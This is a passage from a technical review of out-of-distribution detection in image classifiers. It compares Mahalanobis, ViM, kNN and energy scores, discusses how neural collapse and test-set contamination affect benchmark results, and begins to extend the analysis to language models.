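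Adding a constant to every variance to stabilise the inverse removes this protection. With a constant of 0.001, A's MDS in the third row drops from 25 to 0.025, while the training features score about 2.

### Eight narrow image collections

Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on eight image collections. Four of these each come from a uniform source: colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images and greyscale product pictures of clothing. The other four contain photographs of food, rocks, yoga poses and waste. They withheld about a third of the classes in each collection from training, then tested the detectors on those classes and on eight unrelated collections, including handwritten digits, house numbers and chest X-rays.

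In six of the eight networks, the effective rank (the exponential of the entropy) was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of training classes. It was 13 times the number of classes for the waste photographs and 62 times for the rocks. Yang and colleagues attribute these higher ratios to the variety of images within each class, and treat the two collections as controls.

Yang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged as OOD and is not directly comparable with the other figures quoted here. On the unrelated datasets, the average FPR95 was 25.55% for MDS, 26.43% for ViM, 34.98% for kNN and 52.69% for energy.

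The third row of the table would suggest this order, which also fits a direct measurement by Yang and colleagues. They measured the share of the features' squared length that lay outside the class subspace, which they define by the leading principal directions. The average share was larger for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones in 38 of 40 cases, each with a different collection or choice of held-out classes. The signal was therefore weak but present, and the two scores that adjust for the familiar variation did best. For example, the kidney network had five classes and an effective rank of 5.3, yet MDS had an FPR95 of only 3.7%, against 31.5% for kNN and 79.2% for energy.

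### What the bounds prove

Yang and colleagues also give upper bounds on how much the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images can differ. They make two assumptions:

- Outside the class subspace, the average squared length of both familiar and unfamiliar features is at most $\tau^2$.
- Inside the subspace, unfamiliar features differ from familiar ones by about $\varepsilon$ at most.

For kNN, the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores is then at most $\varepsilon + 4\tau^2$. This distance is the smallest average shift that turns one distribution into the other.

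The stated bound cannot be quite right, because the proof mixes squared and ordinary distances. Suppose each familiar class collapses to a point and every unfamiliar feature lies 0.1 from a class mean, in a direction outside the subspace. Then $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\tau = 0.1$, so the bound is 0.04. But the kNN scores are 0 for familiar images and 0.1 for unfamiliar ones, so their difference exceeds the bound. A correct bound would have to grow in proportion to $\tau$.

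A larger problem is that the bound omits the variation among familiar scores. Detection depends on the size of the difference between the two groups' scores relative to that variation. In the same example, the scores differ by only 0.1, but kNN separates the groups perfectly. Yang and colleagues describe their bounds as a diagnostic tool and do not claim that they are tight.

For energy, the corresponding bound is $\lVert W\rVert\varepsilon + \eta\tau$, where $\lVert W\rVert$ is the largest factor by which the head stretches any vector and $\eta$ is the largest factor for vectors outside the class subspace. Under neural collapse, the weight vectors line up with the class means, so $\eta$ is close to zero. This extends the null-space argument to directions that the head maps almost to zero.

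Their argument about MDS depends on shrinkage. They say distance scores give little weight to low-variance directions, which is true of kNN, but plain MDS gives those directions more weight. If the detector adds a constant $\lambda$ to each variance, however, directions outside the subspace contribute at most their squared deviation divided by $\lambda$. Even a small constant can matter on collapsed features. In the colon network, the within-class variances added up to 0.0067, or about 0.000003 per direction on average, so a constant of 0.00001 would be three times the average variance.

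### Training with a teacher

To preserve the lost directions, Yang and colleagues add a second network during training. This teacher is a frozen DINOv2, which has learned from a wide variety of images. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the teacher's features for the training images, and their class means.
2. Subtract the overall mean from each feature and remove the part that lies in the span of the centred class means. The rest describes style, texture and other properties that do not separate the classes.
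3. Train the ResNet-50 to classify the images as usual, and also train a small extra head to predict the direction of the remaining teacher feature from the ResNet-50's feature.
4. Discard the teacher and the extra head, and apply an ordinary detector to the ResNet-50.

The table gives the average FPR95, again with OOD as positive.

| Score | Unrelated images: ordinary | With teacher | Held-out classes: ordinary | With teacher |
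|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDS | 25.55% | 13.94% | 70.12% | 59.07% |
| ViM | 26.43% | 15.65% | 70.12% | 60.68% |
| kNN | 34.98% | 22.71% | 70.28% | 68.39% |
| Energy | 52.69% | 41.73% | 73.92% | 67.48% |

All four scores improved on both tests. The size of the MDS improvement is uncertain. The table shows a fall of 11.6 points, but the results for the individual collections average 22.5% without the teacher and 15.6% with it, a fall of 6.9 points. The individual kNN results match the table.

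MDS applied directly to the teacher's features had an FPR95 of 1.09% on unrelated images but 81.21% on held-out classes. On the colon images, its AUROC for held-out classes was 28.55%, so it usually rated held-out tissue types as more familiar than known ones. The teacher's features separate tissue from other subjects almost perfectly but give little indication of which tissue types were in the training set.

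Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of DINOv2 on each narrow collection. The FPR95 of MDS rose from 1.09% to 22.30% on unrelated images but fell from 81.21% to 68.30% on held-out classes, and the effective rank declined during fine-tuning. This is the clearest evidence that classification training removes useful directions, because the fine-tuned network started from the same weights as the teacher.

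Adding the teacher during this fine-tuning barely helped on unrelated images, lowering the FPR95 to 21.46%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a student gains little from a teacher with the same initial weights. Another possible reason is that the extra loss uses only images from the narrow collection, so the student can learn to predict the teacher's features for those images without preserving its response to others.

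### Rank is a poor predictor

If low rank caused the errors, networks with a higher rank should detect unfamiliar images better, and the teacher should help most where it raises the rank most. The next table shows the results for each collection, and the arrows show the change with the teacher. The within-class share of the variance is given for the ordinary networks.

| Collection | Classes | Within-class share | Effective rank | MDS, FPR95 on unrelated images |
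|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 0.9% | 5.2 → 12.1 | 12.7% → 0.7% |
| Clothing | 7 | 2.8% | 6.2 → 18.0 | 6.3% → 2.7% |
| Food | 67 | 2.0% | 65.3 → 117.1 | 52.2% → 35.2% |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 7.2% | 5.3 → 9.9 | 3.7% → 0.9% |
| Yoga | 4 | 65.1% | 4.5 → 47.0 | 30.2% → 31.7% |
| Satellite | 7 | 6.5% | 8.1 → 15.9 | 13.7% → 1.8% |
| Waste | 6 | 77.2% | 79.0 → 64.9 | 14.5% → 17.9% |
| Rocks | 5 | 89.5% | 307.9 → 389.3 | 46.5% → 33.9% |

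Without the teacher, the rock network had by far the highest effective rank but the second-highest error. Across the eight networks, the rank correlation between effective rank and error is about 0.5, so a higher effective rank went with slightly worse detection. Other differences between the collections could hide a benefit of high rank. The food and rock networks were also the least accurate classifiers, at 52.9% and 66.5%, and the rock collection has only 1,245 training images, which give a very poor estimate of the covariance in 2,048 dimensions.

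The yoga network also shows that features can have an effective rank close to the number of classes without neural collapse. Almost two thirds of its feature variance lay within classes, but mostly along a few directions.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the link between rank and detection with a chart of five collections, in which larger increases in rank go with larger falls in error. The chart omits the other three collections, food, yoga and waste. On yoga, the rank rose tenfold but MDS did not improve. On waste, the rank fell and the error rose slightly. The results varied greatly with the choice of held-out classes, so neither change in error is reliable, but these two collections do not support a simple link.

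Besides raising the rank, the teacher provides information learned from a much broader set of images, and it increased classification accuracy by 7.7 points on rocks and 4.8 points on food. A method that raised the rank without this outside information would better test whether rank itself matters.

### Experiments in which collapse helps

Other researchers have found that collapse improves detection. *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2022) starts from a benchmark introduced in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023). The benchmark method fits Gaussians to the features of a network with residual connections and spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. Such constraints can prevent a network from mapping different inputs to the same feature.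 For example, if a layer outputs $x + g(x)$, and $g$ changes by at most half as much as its input, then the layer's outputs for two different inputs are at least half as far apart as the inputs.

Haas and colleagues normalised the features of these networks during training and scoring. Neural collapse then appeared earlier, and detection improved substantially with a small fraction of the training time. Ben Ammar and colleagues correctly cite this study as linking collapse to better detection. Yang and colleagues reverse the finding, citing it as evidence that features close to collapse harm detection and that normalisation partly prevents this. The study doesn't isolate the effect of collapse, because Haas and colleagues changed the normalisation rather than collapse alone. They warned at the time that collapse is not a full explanation, and they wrote in their 2023 paper that the connection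 "is not clear".

That later paper treats collapse as an obstacle because collapsed features are all equally long, so their length no longer indicates how familiar an image is. Normalising the features during training makes them equally long while leaving their original lengths free to vary. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 60 epochs, the original length alone detected house numbers with an AUROC of 97.4% and CIFAR-100 images with 88.7%.

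In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) tried to control collapse directly. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and measured the energy score's average FPR95 over eight OOD datasets, with ID as the positive class. Their measure of collapse, NC1, compares variation within classes to variation between them, so lower values mean more collapse.

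Their design uses two parts of the network for different purposes. The main part, the encoder, is trained with an extra loss that pushes each feature away from its nearest neighbour, which counteracts collapse. The next two layers, called the projector, have weights frozen in the regular arrangement that class means approach under neural collapse. The classifier head receives the projector's output, normalised to length one.

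The projector's features were more collapsed than the encoder's and better for detection. On VGG17, an older image network, the projector had an NC1 of 0.393 and an FPR95 of 65.10%, compared with 2.175 and 87.62% for the encoder. But the encoder's features were better for learning to classify new categories, which used information that detection didn't need. The error rate was 41.85% with the encoder's features and 66.36% with the projector's.

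Two layers of a network differ in more than their degree of collapse, so a better comparison is between the frozen projector and one with trainable weights. Freezing the projector lowered NC1 from 0.498 to 0.393 and FPR95 from 74.00% to 65.10%. Normalising its output lowered NC1 from 0.579 to 0.393 and FPR95 from 68.93% to 65.10%.

Other results from the same experiments do not follow this pattern, so NC1 alone does not determine how well the energy score works. A one-layer projector had an NC1 of 0.375, slightly lower than the standard projector's, but its FPR95 was much higher, at 87.37%. Compared with an ordinary network, the full method on a small vision transformer raised NC1 from 2.467 to 2.748 but lowered FPR95 from 90.17% to 83.16%.

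The ordinary networks in this study were also unusually bad detectors. Energy had an FPR95 of 94.92% on VGG17 and 97.40% on a ResNet-18, about what random scores would give. Some of the improvement may come from fixing whatever made energy fail on these networks. Harun and colleagues tested no other score, so we cannot tell from their results whether collapse would help MDS, ViM or kNN.

### Scores that rely on collapse

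Two detectors use the geometry of neural collapse directly. Liu and Qin's method, NCI, uses the third property. If the classes collapse and the weight vectors line up with the class means, each familiar feature, measured from the overall mean $\mu$, points in the same direction as the weight vector $w_c$ of its predicted class. NCI measures this alignment and adds a term for the feature's length:

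$$\text{NCI}(z) = \frac{w_c^{\top}(z-\mu)}{\lVert z-\mu\rVert} + a\,\lVert z\rVert_1.$$

Here $\lVert z\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of $z$, and the user chooses $a$ on validation data. A higher score means *more* familiar. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the features of familiar images were already better aligned early in training than those of house numbers. After 50 epochs, NCI had an AUROC of 94.44%, compared with 91.27% for the largest softmax probability.

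In the three-dimensional example, point A has an alignment of 0.992, which is within the training features' range of 0.970 to 1, so NCI misses it. Point B, (1, 0, 0), is perfectly aligned but much shorter than the training features, and the length term detects it if $a$ is 0.01. Liu and Qin included the length term because alignment works less well on networks whose classes form weaker clusters, such as an ImageNet ResNet-50.

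On Yang and colleagues' ordinary networks, NCI had an average FPR95 of 44.77% on unrelated images, much worse than MDS and ViM, even though most of these networks were close to collapse. A small deviation outside the class subspace hardly changes the angle, and unlike MDS, NCI does not compare the deviation with how much familiar data varies in that direction.

*MahaVar* computes the Mahalanobis distance from the normalised feature to every class and subtracts a multiple of the variance of these distances from the smallest one. This uses the regular spacing of the class means in a collapsed network, where a familiar feature is close to one mean and about equally far from all the others. For example, if ten class means are all a squared distance of 100 apart, a feature at one of them has one squared distance of 0 and nine of 100, which have a variance of 900. A feature perpendicular to all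 the centred class means is equally far from each of them, so the variance is 0.

With ordinary distance, full collapse gives the variance a simple meaning. Let the features and class means be centred, let every feature have length one and every class mean length $R$, and let $P$ be the projection onto the span of the class means. The squared distance to class $c$ is $1 + R^2 - 2z^{\top}\mu_c$, and only the last term varies between classes. Because the means are regularly spaced, the variance is

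$$\frac{4R^2}{C-1}\,\lVert Pz\rVert^2.$$

In this limit, the variance measures only how much of the feature lies in the span of the class means, much as NECO does. *MahaVar* proves that if familiar features lie entirely in this span, no unfamiliar feature can have a higher variance, and only those that also lie in the span can equal it. The variance term therefore cannot distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images when the network maps both into the same subspace.

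In all 22 combinations of network and dataset with at least as many feature dimensions as classes, familiar features had, on average, a larger share of their squared length in the span. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' measurements on narrow collections. But the share is a weak signal by itself. On ImageNet, averaged over three networks, the variance alone had an AUROC of 59.91%. Adding it to MDS on normalised features raised the AUROC from 87.75% to 88.64%.

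The regular arrangement needs at least $C-1$ dimensions, so a ViT with 768 dimensions cannot form it for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. *MahaVar*'s improvement was 0.30 points on this network, compared with 1.19 on a ResNet-50 and 1.20 on Swin-B, which both have enough dimensions. Three networks are too few to show that the number of dimensions explains the difference.

### Familiar spread and unfamiliar deviation

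These findings are compatible if detection depends on how far unfamiliar features deviate in a direction relative to how much familiar features vary in it. Collapse reduces the familiar variation, which helps detection if the unfamiliar deviation remains. Collapse harms detection if the deviation shrinks even more, or if the score measures absolute distance and differences in other directions mask the deviation.

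The breadth of the training data probably affects which of these happens. A network has to respond to many colours, shapes and textures to separate 100 kinds of animals and objects, and an unfamiliar image will differ from the known classes in some of them. It needs far fewer to separate six types of colon tissue. The results of Harun et al. and Yang et al. fit this explanation, but the two studies also differ in their networks, scores and OOD data.

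In Harun and colleagues' network, a loss that spreads out the encoder's features lowered the FPR95 measured after the projector from 67.46% to 65.10%. This small improvement suggests that preserving differences between images early in the network and removing familiar variation late may work better than collapsing features throughout.

Similar forms of supervised contrastive learning, which makes classes compact, have been tested on broad and narrow data. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, it greatly improved kNN on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On Yang and colleagues' narrow collections, it improved kNN on held-out classes, from 70.28% to 64.68% (lower is better), but made it worse on unrelated images, from 34.98% to 44.39%. This would be expected if compact classes help to detect deviations along the directions that separate classes, while the training removes the directions that distinguish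 tissue from house numbers. The results for MDS fit this explanation less well, because contrastive training made it worse on both held-out classes, from 70.12% to 80.76%, and unrelated images, from 25.55% to 32.02%.

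## Which score does best on which models, and why do comparisons disagree?

Müller and Hein ran the broadest comparison of the four scores, using 44 ImageNet networks. They tested every network on the same five OOD sets (NINCO, SSB-Hard, iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and Textures) with fixed settings, such as $k = 1000$ for kNN. The table gives the average FPR95, with MDS applied to unnormalised features.

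| Networks | Energy | kNN | MDS | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 44 | 53.0% | 48.9% | 42.5% | 41.9% |
| 26 pretrained on a larger collection | 40.1% | 42.7% | 36.6% | 34.6% |
| 18 trained only on ImageNet-1K | 71.6% | 57.8% | 50.9% | 52.5% |

ViM and MDS did best, and the small gap between them comes from a single network, a ResNet-50 trained with supervised contrastive learning. Without that network, both average 41.2%. Normalising the features lowers the MDS average to 34.9%, well below the averages of the other three scores. Energy's high average comes mostly from the networks trained only on ImageNet-1K. Energy did slightly better than kNN on the pretrained networks.

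These averages are a poor guide to any particular network. ViM had the lowest FPR95 of the four on 19 networks, MDS on 16, energy on 6 and kNN on 3. The order can reverse almost completely between networks that share an architecture:

| Network | Energy | kNN | MDS | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, augreg | 33.7% | 54.3% | 25.7% | 26.9% |
| ViT-B, augreg2 | 45.9% | 47.5% | 54.2% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 95.9% | 67.8% | 49.5% | 53.1% |
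| ResNet-50, contrastive | 47.3% | 47.0% | 95.5% | 72.0% |

Both ViTs were pretrained on ImageNet-21K with the same recipe, but a change in fine-tuning moved MDS from the best score to the worst. MDS beat energy by 46 points on the ordinary ResNet-50 but lost to it by 48 on the contrastive one.

Feature geometry explains only some of this. On the contrastive ResNet-50, normalisation cuts MDS's error by more than half, so feature length is part of the problem there. Unequal class variances are less informative. On the eleven networks where Müller and Hein measured them, the deviations overlapped heavily, ranging from 0.12 to 0.26 where energy beat MDS and from 0.05 to 0.24 where MDS won. They measured nothing that would explain why energy fails on the ordinary ResNet-50.

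There is better evidence on kNN's weakness with the augreg recipe, where it was the worst of the four scores on all six ViTs. On NINCO, the augreg ViT-B had an FPR95 of 67.7% with kNN, 53.4% with the cosine of the angle to the nearest class mean, and 35.7% with MDS on normalised features. All three scores ignore feature length, so kNN probably does worse largely because it weights all directions equally.

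The ranking also depends on the test images and the training data:

| Familiar data and test sets | Energy | kNN | MDS | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, near-OOD (NINCO, SSB-Hard) | 64.0% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| ImageNet, far-OOD (the other three) | 45.7% | 35.1% | 29.1% | 28.1% |
| CIFAR-100, eight networks | 55.6% | 50.9% | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-10, five networks | 27.1% | 30.7% | 33.8% | 28.0% |

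Energy is nearly as good as MDS and ViM on near-OOD images but much worse than both on far-OOD images, where even kNN beats it by more than ten points. On CIFAR-10, energy has the lowest error and MDS the highest.

### Rank tests on smaller networks

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* compares 22 scores, including energy, MDS and ViM but not plain kNN. The in-distribution datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 regrouped into 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. The networks are VGG-13s (an older convolutional design) trained from scratch with three methods, and ViTs fine-tuned from pretrained weights.

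The study sorts the OOD sets into near, mid and far by their distance from the training data in CLIP's feature space, so a set's group can change with the training data. House numbers, for example, are mid for the CIFAR datasets but far for TinyImageNet.

The study ranks the scores within each test condition rather than averaging their errors, which differ greatly in scale between datasets. A Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance, and pairwise tests then group the top-ranked score with those statistically indistinguishable from it. The pairwise tests do not correct for the number of comparisons. A correction could add scores to a leading group but not remove any, so inclusion in a group is more reliable than exclusion from it.

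| Shift | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Near | energy, largest logit | no single leader; ViM and reconstruction error among the best |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | kernel reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | ViM and its residual alone, among others |

CTM compares a feature with the class means, and fDBD measures the feature's distance to the decision boundaries. The reconstruction error, which has a kernel version that allows curved directions, closely resembles ViM's residual.

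VGG-13's results fit Müller and Hein's averages in one respect, since energy does better on near-OOD than on far-OOD images. On the ViTs, the leading scores mostly use feature components outside the main directions.

*A Systematic Analysis* relates this difference to neural collapse. One of its measures is the misalignment between the class means and the head's weights, which is lower when there is more collapse. It ranged from 0.03 to 0.13 on the VGG-13s and from 0.85 to 1.27 on the ViTs. Scores that compare features with class means should work well when each class is compact and aligned with its weights. But the two groups also differ in architecture and pretraining, so the comparison cannot show that collapse is the cause.

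A further test checks, within each group of networks, whether the scores rank similarly on networks with similar collapse measurements. The correlation was 0.37 to 0.70, and 0.32 to 0.59 after controlling for performance on familiar data. Collapse measurements therefore contain information about the ranking that accuracy does not.

### Filtering features before scoring them

*A Systematic Analysis* also tests whether removing minor directions improves the scores. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions that hold a chosen share of the training variance. If the columns of $P$ are these directions and $\mu$ is the mean, the filter replaces a feature $z$ with

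$$\hat z = PP^{\top}(z-\mu) + \mu.$$

The global version fits $P$ and $\mu$ to all the training features. The class-based version fits them separately for each class and uses the fit for the class the network predicts.

On the VGG-13s, the global filter improved MDS in 50 of 64 comparisons. It also improved CTM, fDBD and NNGuide in 70% to 80% of cases, whereas the class-based filter made CTM significantly worse. On the ViTs, the global filter improved energy and other output-based scores slightly but consistently, and the class-based filter produced the largest gains, especially for reconstruction error.

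The result for MDS agrees with Bolluyt and Comaniciu's experiments, in which dropping low-variance directions usually helped. But MDS was still outside the leading group on the VGG-13s. The filter also has a drawback: it discards the part of the feature that ViM's residual measures.

### One architecture, two opposite results

Sun and colleagues reported an average FPR95 of 87.43% for Mahalanobis distance on an ImageNet ResNet-50, while Müller and Hein reported 49.5%. For energy, Sun and colleagues reported 58.41% and Müller and Hein reported 95.9%, a gap almost as large but in the opposite direction.

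The two studies used different networks. Sun and colleagues' ResNet-50 classified 75.08% of ImageNet images correctly, while Müller and Hein's classified 80.9% correctly. The more accurate network was trained with a newer recipe, and the reversals above show that a new recipe can change which score works.

The test sets also differed. Sun and colleagues used iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, and only iNaturalist and Textures appear in both studies. This difference cannot explain the whole gap for Mahalanobis distance. On the two shared sets, Sun and colleagues measured 97.00% and 55.80%, an average of 76.4%. Müller and Hein's average over iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O was 32.2%, so their three results total 96.6%. Their average on the two shared sets was therefore at most 48.3%, even if their detector caught every OpenImage-O image.

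A third possible difference is the implementation. Müller and Hein used only the final feature, whereas the original Mahalanobis detector combined several layers. When Wang and colleagues added lower layers on BiT, the average AUROC fell to 56%, close to the 55.47% of Sun and colleagues' Mahalanobis baseline. With only the final feature of a ResNet-50 variant, Wang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 88.33%, and an FPR95 of 55.70%, close to Müller and Hein's result. These results suggest that Sun and colleagues' baseline included lower layers, but they don't prove it, because the networks and test sets differ.

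Studies also disagree on whether kNN or Mahalanobis distance works better. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, kNN had the lower average error on every ImageNet network, including a ViT-B/16. In Müller and Hein's study, Mahalanobis distance beat kNN on 35 of 44 networks. Results for Mahalanobis distance also vary between studies of the same architecture. On Textures, Sun and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 70.51% with a ViT-B/16, while Wang and colleagues measured 25.17% with a network of the same name. Comparing such results therefore requires knowing the exact weights, the layers used and whether the features were normalised, as well as the score and architecture.

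### Familiar objects in the test sets

Many OOD test sets contain objects from the training classes, which they should exclude. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of the common test sets for ImageNet. The share that showed an object from an ImageNet class was 59.5% for Places, 41.6% for SSB-Hard, 25.6% for Textures and 20.2% for ImageNet-O. Only OpenImage-O (4.9%) and the iNaturalist plants (2.5%) had few such images.

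Sometimes the classes overlap. Places has a class "hayfield", and ImageNet has a class "hay". In other cases, the image also contains an object from a training class. One photograph of a flying fox, which is not a training class, has oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges and accepted the image, which counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 classified the animal as a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so it rejected the image, which counted as a correct detection.

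The effect on FPR95 can be large. Suppose a share $q$ of the test images is actually familiar, and the detector accepts these as often as other familiar images. If it accepts a share $f$ of the truly unfamiliar ones, the measured value is

$$0.95\,q + (1-q)\,f.$$

On Places, a perfect detector with $f = 0$ would still have an FPR95 of about 56.5%. Sun and colleagues measured 56.46% for kNN on their ViT, which could mean that kNN caught nearly all the truly unfamiliar images, or that it missed many of them but offset those misses by rejecting familiar ones.

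Contamination also hides differences between scores. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the familiar images from Places, a ViT's FPR95 fell by 19.6 points using the largest softmax probability as the score and by 26.3 points using Mahalanobis distance. On Species, a set of iNaturalist photographs, it fell by 25.6 and 33.2 points, respectively.

Their remedy is NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked every image themselves and excluded any that might contain an ImageNet object. On NINCO alone, the averages over Müller and Hein's 44 networks are 53.8% for MDS, 54.9% for ViM, 58.6% for energy and 61.5% for kNN, where lower is better. The oldest baseline, the largest softmax probability, averages 58.9%, so energy barely improves on it and kNN does worse.

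SwinV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21K, shows how much a single contaminated set can matter:

| Test set | Familiar images in the set | Energy | kNN | MDS | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | none | 38.3% | 57.2% | 58.2% | 50.4% |
| SSB-Hard | 41.6% | 47.8% | 82.3% | 81.4% | 75.7% |
| Textures | 20–26%, by version | 50.9% | 35.4% | 41.5% | 35.4% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 26.3% | 18.5% | 23.2% | 15.4% |
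| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 13.9% | 6.8% | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| Average of all five | | 35.5% | 40.0% | 41.6% | 35.7% |
| Average without SSB-Hard | | 32.4% | 29.5% | 31.6% | 25.7% |

Energy has the best average over all five sets but the worst when SSB-Hard is left out. Its SSB-Hard result is also suspicious, because solving the formula for $f$ gives an error of only 14% on the truly unfamiliar images, far below energy's 38.3% on NINCO. More likely, energy rejected many of the images that contain familiar objects, and the benchmark counted those rejections as correct. But energy also beats the other three scores on NINCO, so contamination does not explain all of its success on near-OOD images.

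### Averages, thresholds and tuning

Even with clean test sets, an average depends on which sets it includes. Müller and Hein's benchmark has two near-OOD sets and three far-OOD sets. Over the 44 networks, kNN has a lower average error than energy, but energy would have the lower average if near-OOD results made up more than about two thirds of it.

Test sets on which the scores differ widely also have more influence on the average. On BiT, Wang and colleagues found that the best of nine methods beat the average method by 5.6 points of AUROC on OpenImage-O and 6.1 on iNaturalist, but by 10.5 on Textures and 14.4 on ImageNet-O. A method designed for either of the last two could therefore raise its average a great deal without improving on the other sets.

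A detector that does well on average can also fail on individual classes. In *In or Out?*, a pretrained ViT-B with MDS was the best detector overall, yet it accepted 98% of NINCO's Galápagos fur seals as in-distribution. Networks often confuse these with ImageNet's sea lions. It also accepted 84% of the doughnuts, which are often mistaken for bagels. The fur seals can be recognised, since a ViT trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a fur seal class, identified 92% of them correctly.

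Which score does best can also depend on the metric. Energy had the best FPR95 of the four scores on six of Müller and Hein's networks, but it had the best AUROC on none of those six and on only one of the other 38. On SwinV2-B, energy has a lower FPR95 than MDS (35.5% against 41.6%) but also a lower AUROC (87.0% against 90.6%), so it does better at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images but worse over all thresholds together. Similarly, on the five CIFAR-10 networks, energy has the lowest average FPR95 of the four scores and also the lowest AUROC. A user who plans to accept only 80% of familiar images, to catch more unfamiliar ones, should compare the scores at that threshold.

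The effect of tuning is harder to assess. Krumpl and colleagues tuned on OOD images, which can favour kNN and ViM over energy because energy usually has nothing to tune. *A Systematic Analysis* tuned only on familiar images. Wang and colleagues warn against tuning on the same familiar images that are later used to calculate the FPR95, because this can make the result look better than it is.

The OpenOOD benchmark standardised the test sets and metrics, which removes some of these differences. Even so, no detector in its results was best on every benchmark, according to *A Systematic Analysis*. Studies on medical images also conflict. The same paper cites one study in which no score beat the largest softmax probability across all sources of failure, and another in which feature-based scores did best. The first study also counted ordinary misclassifications as failures, and scores based on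 class probabilities are usually best at detecting those.

### Accuracy is a weak guide

Whether more accurate classifiers are better detectors depends on the score. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that with the largest softmax probability, detection error on NINCO fell almost linearly as accuracy rose. When they used the best score for each network, the relation disappeared. Networks trained only on ImageNet-1K all had similar errors, and most of those pretrained on ImageNet-21K did better. Other kinds of pretraining, such as CLIP's, gave some of the highest accuracies but surprisingly poor detection.

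In Müller and Hein's results, a large augreg ViT and a large DeiT3 both classify 85.8% of ImageNet images correctly, but with the Mahalanobis score (MDS), the ViT has an FPR95 of 21.0% and the DeiT3 has one of 45.3%. Only the ViT was pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

Across Krumpl and colleagues' 56 ResNet-50s, accuracy and AUROC have a near-zero correlation, but their relationship is curved. According to the summary of these results in *A Systematic Analysis*, AUROC rises with accuracy from adversarially trained networks up to the original training recipe. It then falls slightly for recipes that gain accuracy through strong regularisation, such as MixUp and CutMix, which blend training images.

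### What to check before choosing a score

Some useful checks need only the network and familiar data. If feature lengths vary widely within and between classes, MDS may work better on normalised features. A head with fewer classes than feature dimensions has a null space, and feature changes within it do not affect the energy score. Counting false alarms in each class on held-out familiar images is also useful, because a threshold that accepts 95% of images overall may reject most of one class.

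*A Systematic Analysis* tried to predict the best scores from eight measures of neural collapse. It fitted one simple classifier per score on the VGG-13s, then used these classifiers, without any OOD data, to recommend a shortlist of scores for each ResNet-18. The performance gap between the best score on each shortlist and the best of all 22 was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap left by using the strongest single score for every model.

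That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the shortlists contained about eight scores each and the calculation assumes that the user picks the best one. Compared with random shortlists of the same size, which are a fairer baseline, the reduction was about 36% for near and mid shifts and 65% for far ones. The predicted shortlists were no better than random ones on 47 ImageNet networks and on the fine-tuned ViTs, so for now the method works only between closely related convolutional networks.

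Plain black, white and grey images are another simple test, and a broken or covered camera could produce them in practice. *In or Out?* reports that ViM on a pretrained ViT accepted every white image and 46% of the grey ones, while MDS on the same network rejected them all. On a ConvNeXt, both scores accepted every black, white and grey image, whereas the largest softmax probability rejected them all. Passing this test is only weak evidence that a score works on natural images, but failure is a good reason to choose another score or add a separate check.

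Measurements on familiar data cannot settle the choice, however, because they do not show where the network will put unfamiliar images. On SwinV2-B, for example, energy is the best of the four scores on NINCO and the worst on iNaturalist, although the network's weights and training features are the same in both tests. A user therefore also needs examples of the unfamiliar inputs that the system is likely to receive, checked by hand for familiar objects and kept apart from any images used for tuning. Even a few hundred examples are informative. With 400 images, the standard error of an FPR95 near 50% is about 2.5 points, which is small compared with many of the differences between scores on a single network.

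## Do the same patterns hold for language models?

The same patterns partly hold for language models. As with images, distances between a pretrained model's features separate very different kinds of text almost perfectly, but they are much worse at detecting new classes within a familiar kind of text. The evidence is more limited than for images because most studies cover only two or three of the four scores and use small or older models.

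### From many tokens to one feature

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a vector for each token, called a hidden state. A detector needs a single vector for the whole text, which can be either one token's hidden state or the average of all tokens' hidden states (mean pooling). When researchers use one token, they usually take the special first token in models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which process the whole text at once, and the last token in models such as LLaMA, which process it from left to right.

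The choice of token pooling can matter as much as the choice of detector. In *Text-ADBench* (2025), switching one version of Mistral from the last token's embedding to the average over tokens changed the mean result of ten detectors by more than the gap between the best and worst detector.

Averaging over tokens can also erase the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an artificial example in which every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the averages lie near (0, 0), so no score based on the average can separate the two groups.

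"Unfamiliar" also means something different for language models. Pretraining covers many kinds of text, so researchers choose a reference collection and count other kinds of text as OOD, even if pretraining included similar text.

The four scores differ in how easily they carry over:

- **kNN** needs only the stored features of familiar texts, so it works unchanged.
- **MDS** needs class means. Without class labels, one can fit a single Gaussian to all the familiar texts, but *Rainproof* (2022) points out that this is a poor fit when their features form several clusters.
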